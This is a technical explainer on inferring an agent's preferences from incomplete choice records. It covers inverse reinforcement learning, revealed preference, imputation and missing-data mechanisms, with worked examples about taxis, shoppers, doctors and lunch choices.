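# Inferring preferences when some choices were not observed

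## What the problem is and the terms it needs

Preference inference is the estimation of what an agent, such as a shopper, taxi driver, doctor or robot, values from the choices it makes. Economists use purchases and prices to estimate what they call utility. Machine learning researchers use sequences of actions to estimate a reward function, which assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent values it. Most methods in both fields start from a complete record of the agent's choices, but many real records have gaps because a sensor failed or part of the file was removed under a privacy rule.

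One remedy is imputation, which replaces each missing choice with a value or a set of weighted values. This requires a rationality assumption, meaning a stated link between what the agent values and what it chooses. The observer uses the assumption to infer what the missing choices probably were, then estimates the reward from the completed record. The filled-in choices therefore depend on the preferences the observer is trying to learn, and much of the method consists of preventing this circularity from producing false confidence.

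Suppose a city wants to know how its taxi drivers weigh travelling time against awkward turns, and it has GPS traces of their trips. The signal drops in places, so a cab disappears at one junction and reappears several streets away. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Missing Data* (Mai, Low and colleagues, 2019) uses 1,832 taxi trajectories on a network of 7,288 road segments. It describes each move between segments by four features, including left turns, U-turns and travelling time, and estimates a weight for each. On the complete routes all four weights were negative, meaning the drivers behaved as if they wanted to avoid each feature. The researchers then deleted parts of the routes. These gaps are artificial, but they allowed the researchers to check what they learned from the incomplete routes against the full ones.

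The city must recover those weights when part of each route is missing. A missing choice is a decision by the driver that the city recorded only partly or not at all.

Missing choices are easy to confuse with missing information, where the records contain every choice but lack something the decision-maker knew. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) studies this second kind of gap. In its example, doctors give Treatment A to patients with low blood pressure, a quarter of the total, and Treatment B to everyone else. If the dataset omits blood pressure, a standard analysis may conclude that B is the better treatment and that a quarter of the doctors act suboptimally. The two kinds of gap can occur together. An observer who lacks the blood pressures and some of the treatments would usually fill in B for the missing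 treatments, including for patients who received A.

### States, actions and the Boltzmann formula

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act to collect reward. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definitions. A state is the situation the agent is in, such as the road segment the taxi is on. An action is something it can do there, such as turning left. A policy assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to each state. The reward is the immediate payoff of taking an action in a state, while value is the total reward the agent can expect from that point on. A slow side street that leads to a fast road has low reward and high value. A trajectory is the sequence of states the agent passes through and the actions it takes.

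To fill a gap, the observer needs a probability for each action the agent might have taken. The most common source is Boltzmann rationality. Write Q(s, a) for the value of taking action a in state s and choosing well afterwards. The probability of the action is then

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b)),

where the sum in the denominator runs over all actions b open to the agent. When beta is zero the agent picks at random, and as beta grows it takes the best action more and more reliably. Suresh and Doshi (2021), in *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise*, let beta run from 0 to 1, but that is their own convention and the formula sets no upper limit.

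For a single choice between two options the formula reduces to

ln(P(A) / P(B)) = β × (value of A − value of B).

Choices of this sort reveal only the product on the right, so an agent with strong preferences who chooses carelessly can leave the same record as one with weak preferences who chooses carefully.

An observer can use the formula without assuming that the agent makes mistakes. *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pitombeira-Neto, Santos and colleagues, 2021) assumes that drivers always take their best route, and attributes the apparent randomness to features of the reward that an outside observer cannot see. Whether the randomness comes from mistakes or from unseen features, a missing choice has a range of plausible values, and filling it in with a single value discards that uncertainty.

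### What the two traditions do with a complete record

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes a set of trajectories and everything about the decision problem except the reward, and finds the reward function that best explains the trajectories. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) define the problem as one in which all the trajectories are "perfectly observed". A typical algorithm starts with a guess at the reward, works out how an agent with that reward would act, compares the result with the recorded behaviour, adjusts the guess and repeats. A learned reward can apply in situations where copied behaviour does not. In an example from Gammelli and colleagues, a robot learns to cross a city from an expert's routes. A preference for roads with higher speed limits still applies at a junction the expert never visited, where a copied rule such as "turn right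 here" is useless. Many rewards fit the same behaviour, however. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. Each method therefore adds a criterion for choosing among the candidates. Maximum-entropy IRL, for example, selects the least committal explanation that matches the expert's average features. This ambiguity exists even when every choice is observed, so imputing missing choices does not remove it.

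Economists' revealed preference approach uses comparisons instead of probabilities. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) surveys the theory. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when another would have cost no more, the first is revealed preferred to the second, and strictly so if the second was cheaper. The central test, GARP, forbids any cycle (a chain of these comparisons that leads from a basket back to itself) containing a strict step. Afriat's theorem of 1967 states that a record of prices and purchases passes this test exactly when some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function makes every purchase the best the shopper could afford. If utility did not have to be increasing, indifference between all baskets could explain any record.

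The theorem also gives a procedure. Number the purchases, and write p^t for the prices and x^t for the basket at purchase t. The record passes if there are utility numbers u^t and positive multipliers λ^t that satisfy

u^s ≤ u^t + λ^t p^t · (x^s − x^t)

for every pair of purchases s and t. A computer can check this with ordinary linear programming. The numbers are not unique, and *Revealed Rationality* (2026) makes the point that many utility functions may fit the same finite set of choices. Where IRL usually reports a best estimate, revealed preference leaves a set of possibilities.

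How small that set is depends on the setting. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (Crawford and Tian, 2026) measures the fraction of all possible spending patterns that passes the test. In an example with two budgets, the fraction is about 0.82 with two goods and 0.95 with three. The paper also proves that, under mild conditions on prices, the fraction approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of goods grows. If nearly any purchase would have been consistent, requiring consistency rules out very few possibilities for a missing purchase.

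### The likelihood of an incomplete record

Suppose now that part of the record is gone. *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses a compact notation: Y is the observed portion of a trajectory, Z is one way of completing the hidden portion, and X is the two together. For a given reward function R, the probability of what the observer has on file is

P(Y | R) = Σ_Z P(Y, Z | R),

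with the sum running over every possible completion. Statisticians call this the observed-data likelihood. Each term is the probability of one complete trajectory, which the observer finds by multiplying together the chance of the starting state, the policy's probability for each action and the chance that each action led to the state that followed. Suresh and Doshi build their method on this sum for a robot that learns to sort onions from a human worker whom other objects sometimes block from view.

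In the taxi case, suppose three routes connect the last point before the signal failed to the first point after it. Under the current guess at the reward, a driver at the earlier point would take them with probabilities 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. The gap then contributes a factor of 0.50 to the likelihood, which is the probability of getting from one point to the other by any route. Hard imputation, which fills each gap with the most likely choice and treats it as observed, keeps the route with probability 0.30 and discards the other two. The next estimate of the reward will then be biased towards the features of that route.

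The sum is the target because it uses all of the record and adds nothing to it, but it is often too long to write out. Forty missing choices between two options have 2⁴⁰ completions, about a trillion, and a road network has far more. Imputation replaces the full sum with a manageable number of completions. This is justified because, by a standard identity, the slope of the log of the observed-data likelihood equals the average slope of the log-likelihood over completed records, with each completion weighted by its probability given Y and R. An observer who draws completions with those probabilities and averages the slopes is therefore maximizing the same likelihood as one who computes the sum. Because the probabilities depend on R, in practice the observer has to alternate between filling the gaps and re-estimating the reward.

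The analysis so far ignores why the gaps occur, and this is legitimate only under certain conditions. Donald Rubin set out the framework in 1976, and *Block-Conditional Missing at Random Models for Missing Data* (2011) summarizes it. Data are missing completely at random if the occurrence of gaps depends on none of the values, recorded or not. They are missing at random if it depends only on recorded values, and missing not at random if it depends on the missing values themselves. In the first two cases the observer can usually ignore the cause of the gaps and use the likelihood above. *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (2013) adds the condition that the parameters behind the gaps be distinct from those behind the data, and criticizes writers for using the terms inconsistently. Here, a gap is ignorable if, given what was recorded, its occurrence does not depend on the missing choice.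 If a GPS unit fails more often at rush hour, the gaps are ignorable as long as the city knows the time of each trip, but if it fails because the driver took the tunnel, they are not.

### One hundred choices, forty of them missing

A small example shows the effect of imputation. An agent chooses 100 times between the same two options, A and B. The observer recorded 60 of these choices, and the agent took A in 42 of them, a share of 0.7. If the agent is Boltzmann-rational and the gaps are ignorable, the estimate of beta times the value difference between A and B is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, with a standard error of 1/√(60 × 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.28.

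The observer could drop the 40 missing choices. Hard imputation would fill in all of them with A, since A is the more likely choice each time. The observer could also fill them in using the recorded proportion, which gives 28 As and 12 Bs. The table shows what happens if the observer then counts the filled-in choices as real.

| Treatment of the 40 gaps | Share of A | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
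|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 42 of 60 | 0.85 | 0.28 | 0.30 to 1.40 |
| Fill all with A | 82 of 100 | 1.52 | 0.26 | 1.01 to 2.03 |
| Fill 70 to 30 | 70 of 100 | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.42 to 1.27 |

Filling every gap with A nearly doubles the estimate, and the new interval excludes the value that the real choices support. Each guess was reasonable on its own, but together they describe an agent who never chose B in 40 attempts. For an agent who chooses A 70% of the time, the probability of that is about six in ten million.

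The damage from the 70-to-30 filling is less visible. The estimate is right, but its standard error of 0.22 is calculated as if all 100 choices had been observed, when only 60 were and the other 40 were filled in from the estimate itself. Multiple imputation, which fills the gaps several times with random draws and pools the analyses, is intended largely to restore the lost uncertainty. In the simulations of *Addressing Missing Exposures in Causal Inference* (2026), where the missing item was the treatment or condition whose effect the researchers wanted to measure, intervals from single imputation contained the true effect 76 to 85% of the time, compared with 96 to 98% for multiple imputation.

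In this example, dropping the gaps loses no information, as the observed-data likelihood shows. Let p be the probability that the agent takes A. The recorded choices contribute p⁴²(1 − p)¹⁸. Each gap contributes the probability of A plus the probability of B, which is p + (1 − p) = 1, so the forty gaps leave the likelihood unchanged. Imputed choices add no evidence, and *Regression with missing Ys* (2016) reaches the same conclusion for regression, where imputed outcomes typically contain no information about the relationship being studied and contribute only noise. It recommends imputing as usual, then deleting the cases with imputed outcomes before the analysis. It allows for exceptions in which the imputed values carry extra information, but that information must be substantial to outweigh the noise.

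Those exceptions are the reason to impute choices, and they arise when something else in the record gives evidence about the missing choice. Suppose that 90% of A choices and 20% of B choices leave a receipt, that the observer knows these rates, and that the observer can see whether each of the 40 gaps has a receipt. A gap with a receipt then contributes a factor of 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) to the likelihood, which varies with p. The correct probability of A is 0.91 for a gap with a receipt and 0.23 for a gap without one, instead of 0.70 for every gap. At these rates, the 40 gaps provide as much information as about 19 recorded choices, and the standard error falls from 0.28 to about 0.25. The extra information comes from the receipts, and imputation is only a way to use it.

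Leaving such information out can bias the estimate. *Addressing Missing Exposures in Causal Inference* reports that omitting the later outcome from the imputation model made the estimated effect about 46% too low, even though the outcome did not influence which exposures were missing. Data recorded after a missing choice can matter in the same way. For example, a taxi's next GPS reading shows where the unrecorded turns led and how long they took, which rules out routes that could not have got the taxi there in time.

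## Establish which choices are missing and why

Before filling a gap in the record, the observer should find out what is missing and why. What is missing determines how much the observer can infer about the missing choice from the rest of the record. The observed-data likelihood ignores the cause of the gap, so whether it gives the right answer depends on what that cause was.

### Gaps in a trajectory

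The easiest gap to fill is a missing action between two recorded states. If a taxi was on one road segment and then on the next, only one turn connects them. The task is harder when the observer does not know what the actions do. *Imitating Latent Policies from Observation* (Edwards, Sahni and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that works from sequences of states without actions. It infers "latent actions", unnamed causes of the changes between states, and estimates how likely the expert is to use each one. A small amount of interaction with the environment then shows which real action produces which change. Two actions that always lead to the same state remain indistinguishable, but this matters only if the agent values them differently, for instance if one takes more effort.

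A missing state is a bigger problem. A left turn at an unknown junction could be a detour or the shortest way home, so the observer needs other evidence of where the agent was. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations* (Shahryari and Doshi, 2017) studies a learner trying to get past a robot that patrols a perimeter. The learner cannot see the whole patrol, but it can hear the robot move, and it has a model of how likely each sound is for each state and action. How much it can learn about the robot's reward depends on how well the sounds distinguish between those states and actions.

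When a stretch of a trajectory is missing, the recorded points on either side limit where the agent could have gone. The longer the stretch, the more routes fit between those points. Mai and colleagues show that the likelihood can still be computed when many stretches are missing.

### Decisions that left no trace

Some records do not even show that a decision took place. For example, a shop's sales file omits customers who looked around and left without buying. *Joint Estimation of Discrete Choice Model and Arrival Rate* (2020) separates complete data from two poorer kinds of record, both of which omit these customers. Transaction data list each purchase and the products available at the time, while sales data give only the total sold in each period.

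Under the Boltzmann formula, the ratio of two products' purchase probabilities depends only on the values of those two products, so how customers value the products relative to each other can still be inferred from sales. But if the same products are always in stock, sales do not show how customers value them relative to buying nothing, because 100 sales could come from 110 keen visitors or 10,000 indifferent ones. A retailer would not necessarily know the share of visitors who leave without buying, as *Bayesian Inference of Arrival Rate and Substitution Behavior* (2015) points out. The model in *Demand Estimation from Sales Transaction Data* (2020) therefore takes market-share information as an input, alongside sales and availability.

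In other records, certain options never appear. *Axiomatization of Random Utility Model with Unobservable Alternatives* (Kono, Saito and Sandroni, 2023) gives the example of a city where company revenues show how many people take the bus or the train, but not how many walk or drive. Subtracting the bus and train shares from the total gives the combined share of walkers and drivers. If different neighbourhoods have different options and the same mix of preferences, comparing them also bounds the share of each. Researchers often combine all the unrecorded options into a single "outside option", which discards some of these restrictions and gives looser bounds.

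### Missing menus

A choice reveals a preference only relative to the menu, the set of options the agent chose from. The denominator of the Boltzmann formula sums over the menu, so a wrong menu gives wrong probabilities for both recorded and missing choices. Missing prices cause the same problem in revealed preference analysis, because prices determine which baskets a shopper could afford.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive, brightly packaged bag of peanuts because they did not notice the larger, cheaper bag beside it. A robot that assumes they compared both bags will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

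The researchers then simulated different kinds of errors in the menu the robot assumed the human had. Some errors did no harm on average. If the real and assumed menus both include the best option, and one menu contains the other, swapping them turns a harmful case into an equally helpful one, so the effects cancel when both cases are equally likely. The worst results came when the assumed menu included a best option that the human did not have and left out some options that the human did have. In the extreme case, the robot inferred the opposite of the true reward.

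The observer must know something about the menus to learn anything. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019) estimates preferences without observing menus, but it requires a known minimum menu size. If that minimum is one, the model has no empirical content, because every agent might have taken the only option available. Even good estimates of preferences may not be enough to impute the missing choices. *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* (2026) cites an earlier survey's point that an analyst who knows the preference parameters may still be unable to calculate choice probabilities without knowing the distribution of menus.

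With extra structure, preferences can be inferred even when menus are missing. In shops that count stock only when they replenish it, nobody knows when a product sold out, so the menu each customer faced is unknown. In *Demand Estimation with Unobserved Stockout Substitution*, Wang, Jiang and Chen (2026) maximize the exact likelihood for this case under the multinomial logit model, which is the same as the Boltzmann formula. Their method handles 2,000 products over 2,000 selling periods in under ten minutes.

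Under the same formula, part of the menu can also be enough. *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set* (2026) builds on a 1978 result by the economist Daniel McFadden. If the true menu has ten options, the analyst can keep the chosen one, draw two of the others at random, and still get consistent estimates, as long as the analysis corrects for the sampling rule. Leaving out real options by a known rule is therefore safer than adding options the agent never considered.

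A complete record of menus can also mislead if whoever sets the menus knows the customers' tastes. *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (Wang, 2026) gives the example of a delivery platform where half the users prefer sushi and half prefer pizza. The platform adds an expensive sushi restaurant, from which nobody orders, to the listings of 90% of the sushi lovers and 10% of the pizza lovers. Among users who see it, 90% order from the original sushi restaurant, compared with 10% of those who do not. The expensive restaurant therefore appears to make the original one nine times as popular, although it changed nobody's choice. Wang proves that rational people facing menus assigned in this way can produce any pattern of choices. By also using how often each menu appeared, he finds that exactly 50% of all users would order from the original sushi restaurant if everyone saw only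 the two original restaurants, and between 45% and 50% if everyone saw all three.

### What counts as an action

The record so far has consisted of choices, but someone first has to extract those choices from raw data. *IRL in general environments*, a proposal posted on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI alignment research, notes that descriptions of IRL often leave this step unspecified, along with the set of available actions. Steinhardt and Evans, writing on the same site, give the example of a video of two pilots in which the frames jump forward in time and an action may be as slight as a nod. If someone attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex, it is unclear whether the blow is a choice that reveals anything about the pilot's values. Software that labels actions in the video will either count the blow as a choice or not, and the IRL analysis cannot correct that label because it never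 observes the mental process behind the blow.

The same difficulty arises with purchases. *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings* (Chen, Fuh and Tsai, 2026) uses records from an online wine retailer and treats buying one category of wine but not another as choosing the first over the second. The customer may never have seen the second, so well-displayed wines can look better liked than they are. The paper corrects for this by estimating how visible each category is and giving more weight to comparisons between categories that are rarely visible together. For example, if one category is visible 80% of the time and another 10%, both are visible 8% of the time, and each recorded comparison between them counts 12.5 times. The method made better recommendations than a benchmark based on popularity, particularly for wines the customer had not bought before. The correction requires that visibility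 depend only on recorded features of the wines. This is doubtful here, because a pair enters the data only if the customer bought exactly one of the two.

### Three mechanisms

The three missing-data mechanisms have exact definitions in terms of g(m | y), the probability of the pattern of gaps m given all the choices y, whether recorded or not.

- **Missing completely at random:** g(m | y) is the same for every y.
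- **Missing at random:** g(m | y) is the same for every y that agrees with the recorded choices.
- **Missing not at random:** g(m | y) varies with the missing choices even when the recorded ones stay fixed. *Bernoulli amputation* (2024) observes that standard references define this case only as the failure of the previous condition.

The full likelihood sums P(y | R) × g(m | y) over every completion of the record. If the choices are missing at random, g has the same value in every term and factors out of the sum as a constant. The same reward then maximizes the likelihood with or without g, so the observer can ignore why the choices are missing.

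*What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* distinguishes two versions of the condition. For the best estimate of the reward, the condition only has to hold for the pattern of gaps that actually occurred. Standard errors and confidence intervals describe what would happen in repeated samples, so for them it should hold for every pattern that could have occurred. *Missing at random, likelihood ignorability and model completeness* (2004) proves that for families of distributions that are "complete" in a technical sense, the observer can ignore the cause of the gaps only if the data are missing at random. There are exceptions outside those families.

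The table applies the definitions to some typical gaps.

| Gap | Cause | Mechanism | Ignorable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's turn | The log drops every tenth entry | Completely at random | Yes |
| Doctor's treatment | Staff skip entries on busy nights, and the record includes the date | At random | Yes |
| Doctor's treatment | The same, but the record omits the date and doctors treat patients differently on busy nights | Not at random | No |
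| Customer's decision | The shop records only purchases | Not at random | No |

The two treatment rows have the same physical cause, so adding a column such as the date can make an imputation valid.

### When one option is recorded half as often

Suppose an agent chooses A 70% of the time, but a choice of B is only half as likely to enter the record. If every choice of A enters it, 100 choices leave 70 As, 15 Bs and 15 gaps. The observer estimates beta times the value difference as ln(0.7/0.15) = 1.54, when the correct figure is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. Writing r_A and r_B for the two recording rates,

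ln(0.7 r_A / 0.3 r_B) = ln(0.7/0.3) + ln(r_A / r_B),

so the estimate is too high by exactly ln 2, or 0.69. More data does not help. After 100 choices the 95% interval runs from about 0.98 to 2.10, and after 10,000 it runs from 1.48 to 1.60. Both exclude the truth, and the second looks far more precise.

Imputation that treats the gaps as ignorable repeats the mistake. A makes up 82% of the recorded choices, so the observer would fill about 12 of the 15 gaps with A, although the agent chose B in all 15.

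An observer who knew the recording rates could do much better. If choices of A always enter the record, every gap must be a B, and the count returns to 70 and 30. In general, with p for the probability of A, each gap contributes

p(1 − r_A) + (1 − p)(1 − r_B)

to the likelihood. This varies with p whenever the two rates differ, so gaps that are not ignorable can themselves be evidence about the agent's preferences.

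That works only if the observer can see that a choice took place. If missing choices leave no record, the observer needs the true share of each option from another source. *A Data Fusion Approach for Ride-sourcing Demand Estimation* (2022) uses such shares to correct a logit model. The correction term for each option is the log of the ratio of its sample share to its population share. Here the terms are ln(0.824/0.7) = 0.16 for A and ln(0.176/0.3) = −0.53 for B. They differ by ln 2, which is the error to remove.

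The error is constant for each option, so a model with a separate constant for each option absorbs the error in those constants, and its weights on features such as price remain correct. A route model that describes every move by a few shared features has no such constants, so the error distorts its weights on turns and travel time. If the observer knows neither the recording rates nor the true shares, a sensitivity analysis can show how much the estimate changes under different assumed ratios.

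### When the record lacks what the agent knew

A good decision-maker can look irrational even when every choice is recorded, if the information behind those choices is missing. In Benac and colleagues' blood-pressure example, the dataset omits the reading that determines the treatment. Treatment B is chosen 75% of the time, so the Boltzmann formula gives it an advantage of ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 for every patient and counts each use of Treatment A as a mistake. No reward based on the recorded information can do better, because it would have to favour both treatments for patients who look identical in the data.

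The observer may also know something that the person did not. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes the person knew it was closed will wrongly infer that they wanted a walk rather than a drink.

The treatment data could mean either that the doctors err a quarter of the time or that they know something missing from the record. Benac and colleagues assume the latter and estimate how much information would have to be missing for the doctors' actions to be near-optimal. Their method, minimum-perturbation IRL, first runs ordinary IRL on the recorded observations to find a base reward, shared by all trajectories, that explains as much of the behaviour as possible.

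The method then freezes the base reward and gives each trajectory its own adjustment. In trajectory n, the reward for taking action a in recorded state x becomes

r(x, a) = r_base(x, a) + Σ_k κ(x, μ_k) z_n(k, a).

Each μ_k is a point in the space of recorded states, and κ is a bell-shaped weight that fades with distance from it. The number z_n(k, a) is a bonus or penalty for taking action a near that point. The algorithm searches for adjustments that make the recorded actions near-optimal, while penalizing the size of the adjustments. Another penalty keeps the unadjusted policy close to the one from the first phase, so any improvement has to come from the adjustments. The average total absolute value of the z_n measures how much information may be missing.

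The researchers tested the method on navigation tasks, a cancer simulator and intensive-care records. In the navigation tasks, simulated experts turned left or right according to a hidden variable, and the learner saw only their positions. The cancer simulator involved monthly decisions about chemotherapy. The intensive-care records came from 1,684 real admissions of patients with low blood pressure. Doctors could give these patients fluids, a drug to raise their blood pressure, both or neither. In the cancer and intensive-care tests, the researchers hid some of the recorded features from the learner.

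| Task | Information available to the learner | Actions matched by base reward | After adjustment | Size of adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one turn | Position | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation, two linked turns | Position | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two independent turns | Position | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Cancer | All features but one | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Cancer | Time and two tissue measures | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
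| Cancer | Time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | All recorded features | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and weakly predictive features | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The navigation percentages cover only the places where the hidden variable matters. Elsewhere the base reward already matched nearly every action.

The gains in accuracy are weak evidence for the method, because each trajectory's adjustment is fitted to that trajectory's own actions, and a large enough adjustment could reproduce any sequence. The sizes of the adjustments are more informative. One hidden binary fact required an adjustment of about 1.2 in the first navigation task and 1.1 in the second, while two independent facts required 2.7. In intensive care, using weakly predictive features alongside the time barely changed the size, but using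 all the recorded features cut it by more than half. The adjustments also appeared in the right places. With only the time available in the cancer simulator, the base reward did badly around months 3, 9 and 22, and the method made large adjustments near those months.

In the navigation tasks, a recorded first turn is enough to fill in a missing second turn when one hidden fact controls both, but it does not help when the turns are independent.

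The method does not recover the missing information, and Benac and colleagues do not use it to fill in missing values. It also assumes that the people making the choices are experts. An adjustment of 5.63 remains when all the intensive-care features are included. This could reflect bedside observations that nobody recorded, but it could equally reflect mistakes or doctors with different aims.

Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, shows which assumptions are needed to distinguish private information from error. He studied judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial based on how likely they are to return to court. If judges may have any private information and nothing limits how often detained defendants would have failed to appear, some combination of preferences and information can explain any pattern of decisions. Two further assumptions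 make a test possible. The first is that some defendant characteristics affect the judge's estimate of the risk but not how much the judge minds detaining the defendant. The second is an upper limit on how often detained defendants would have failed to appear, which he derives from the nearly random assignment of judges to cases. A judge fails the test if, among otherwise comparable defendants, some group the judge released failed to appear more often than the upper limit for a group the judge detained.

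By this test, at least 20% of New York City judges made systematic mistakes between 2008 and 2013. An observer who assumed these judges were experts would attribute their mistakes to private knowledge and repeat those mistakes when inferring any missing decisions.

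## Choose the rationality assumption that will fill the gaps

Different rationality assumptions can give different answers for the same missing choice, even when the observer already knows what the agent values.

### One missing lunch

Suppose an office worker stops each day at a junction where three streets lead to a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and a doughnut shop. One day's choice is missing. Each meal gives one reward immediately and another an hour later. The café meal gives 0 and then 2, noodles give 0 and then 1, and doughnuts give 3 and then −3. The totals are 2, 1 and 0, so the worker values the café most. The table shows the probability of each meal under seven rationality assumptions, with beta set to 1 from the third row down.

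| Assumption | How the worker chooses | Café | Noodles | Doughnuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact optimality | Always takes the best meal | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Consistency alone | Never contradicts an earlier choice | Possible | Excluded | Possible |
| Boltzmann rationality | Usually takes better meals | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Maximum causal entropy | The same, but the noodle street has three shops | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.06 |
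| False belief | Is 80% sure that the café is closed | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| Limited planning | Considers only the immediate effect | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.91 |
| Time inconsistency | Gives later effects half weight | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.51 |

Each of the three meals is the most likely one under at least two of these assumptions, so hard imputation could fill in any of them.

### Optimality and consistency

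Exact optimality is the strongest assumption. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat it as the limit of the Boltzmann formula as beta grows. Each recorded choice then requires the chosen option to be worth at least as much as every alternative. An observer who recorded a single doughnut lunch would have to conclude that doughnuts are worth at least as much as the café meal.

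Optimal behaviour also reveals little about the options the agent rejects. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that it shows which actions are best but, outside special cases, not how the agent ranks whole courses of action. If the worker always went to the café and the missing choice falls on a day when it was closed, the record gives no reason to predict noodles over doughnuts. A Boltzmann-rational worker would have bought each occasionally, and the frequencies in the table imply a 73% chance of noodles on that day.

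Revealed preference and its test, GARP, assume only that choices are consistent, which requires no numerical values. Suppose the worker once chose the café when noodles were also available, and the record contains no choice involving doughnuts. If the worker is never indifferent between meals, choosing noodles on the missing day would contradict the earlier choice. The worker could still have chosen the café or the doughnuts, and the consistency assumption gives no probabilities for them.

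### Boltzmann rationality and its sequential form

Boltzmann rationality gives every option some probability, so an occasional doughnut lunch is consistent with it. Jeon and colleagues derive its formula from satisficing, which means settling for an option that is good enough. Their agent falls short of the best reward by a fixed amount on average and is otherwise as random as possible. In the lunch example, a beta of 1 corresponds to an average shortfall of 0.42. An agent that tolerates a larger shortfall has a lower beta.

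The formula can also describe an agent who makes no mistakes but has reasons the observer cannot see, like the taxi drivers in the model of Pitombeira-Neto and colleagues. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives conditions under which this holds exactly. In the lunch example, the worker would add a private shock, such as a passing mood, to the value of each meal, with the shocks following a roughly bell-shaped Gumbel distribution. Beta is then the inverse of the scale of the shocks.

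This derivation usually assumes that the shocks are independent from one occasion to the next. A worker who bought noodles the day before the gap and the day after may have had a craving that week, but the imputed probability of noodles is still 0.24. Rawat and Rust call the independence assumption restrictive and attribute its use to computational convenience.

Maximum causal entropy extends the idea to sequences of choices. The agent seeks reward but also keeps its choices as random as it can at each step, using only what it has seen so far. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the equations for a beta of 1:

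V(s) = ln Σ_a exp Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)].

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and γ is a discount factor that reduces the weight of later rewards. The calculation starts at the last step, where Q is the reward, and works backwards. For the Boltzmann-rational agent described earlier, the first line would instead be the value of the best action.

The difference appears when an action leads to further choices. If the noodle street has three shops, each worth 1, its value is ln(3e) = 2.10, slightly more than the café's 2. Under the private-shock interpretation, three shops give the worker three chances that something will appeal that day. This is reasonable if the worker sees the shops as different, but not if they are three counters selling the same bowl. On a road network, the same effect can assign too many imputed trips to a street that splits into several nearly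 identical lanes.

### False beliefs, short horizons and temptation

The Boltzmann formula treats departures from the best choice as noise, but many human errors follow a pattern. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) keep the formula but calculate the values that enter it from the agent's beliefs, which may be false. If the worker is 80% sure that the café is closed, and a wasted walk is worth 0, the café's expected value falls from 2 to 0.4 and noodles become the most likely lunch.

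The observer rarely knows such beliefs exactly. As the worker's confidence that the café is closed rises from 0 to 100%, the probability of choosing the café falls from 0.67 to 0.21. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies this problem for AI systems. Behaviour only partly reveals an agent's model of the world, so the paper works out the set of actions the agent might take. An observer could likewise work out the set of options a person might have chosen when a choice is missing.

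Limited planning changes which consequences count. A worker who considers only the immediate effect compares 0, 0 and 3, and nearly always buys doughnuts.

Evans and colleagues model time inconsistency with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward at delay d counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. With k equal to 1 and delays in hours, the worker at the junction values the café at 1, noodles at 0.5 and doughnuts at 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. An hour earlier, the worker valued them at 0.67, 0.33 and 0.5 respectively. The worker therefore sets out for the café but is tempted by doughnuts at the junction.

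A "naive" agent does not foresee this change of mind, while a "sophisticated" one does and may take a longer route to avoid the doughnut shop. The distinction affects how an observer should complete a partly recorded trajectory. If the last recorded position is on the way to the café, a standard model will complete the trip there, but a naive agent whose route passes the doughnut shop may well have stopped at the shop instead.

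The researchers' algorithm estimates preferences, beliefs, discounting and noise together. In one test, the agent visited the doughnut shop in two episodes and the café in one, yet the algorithm gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. This probability rose when the researchers used a prior that made high noise less likely. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise. In a related experiment, 120 people judged explanations of an agent's route and rated those involving temptation highest. They had already seen evidence that the agent preferred the café, so the experiment shows that the model resembles ordinary judgement, but not that it recovers unknown preferences.

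*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) provides a more general framework that separates how an agent forms beliefs from how it acts on them, and allows for bias in both. The drawback of this flexibility is that the observer must estimate more quantities from a record already missing some choices.

### What behaviour cannot settle

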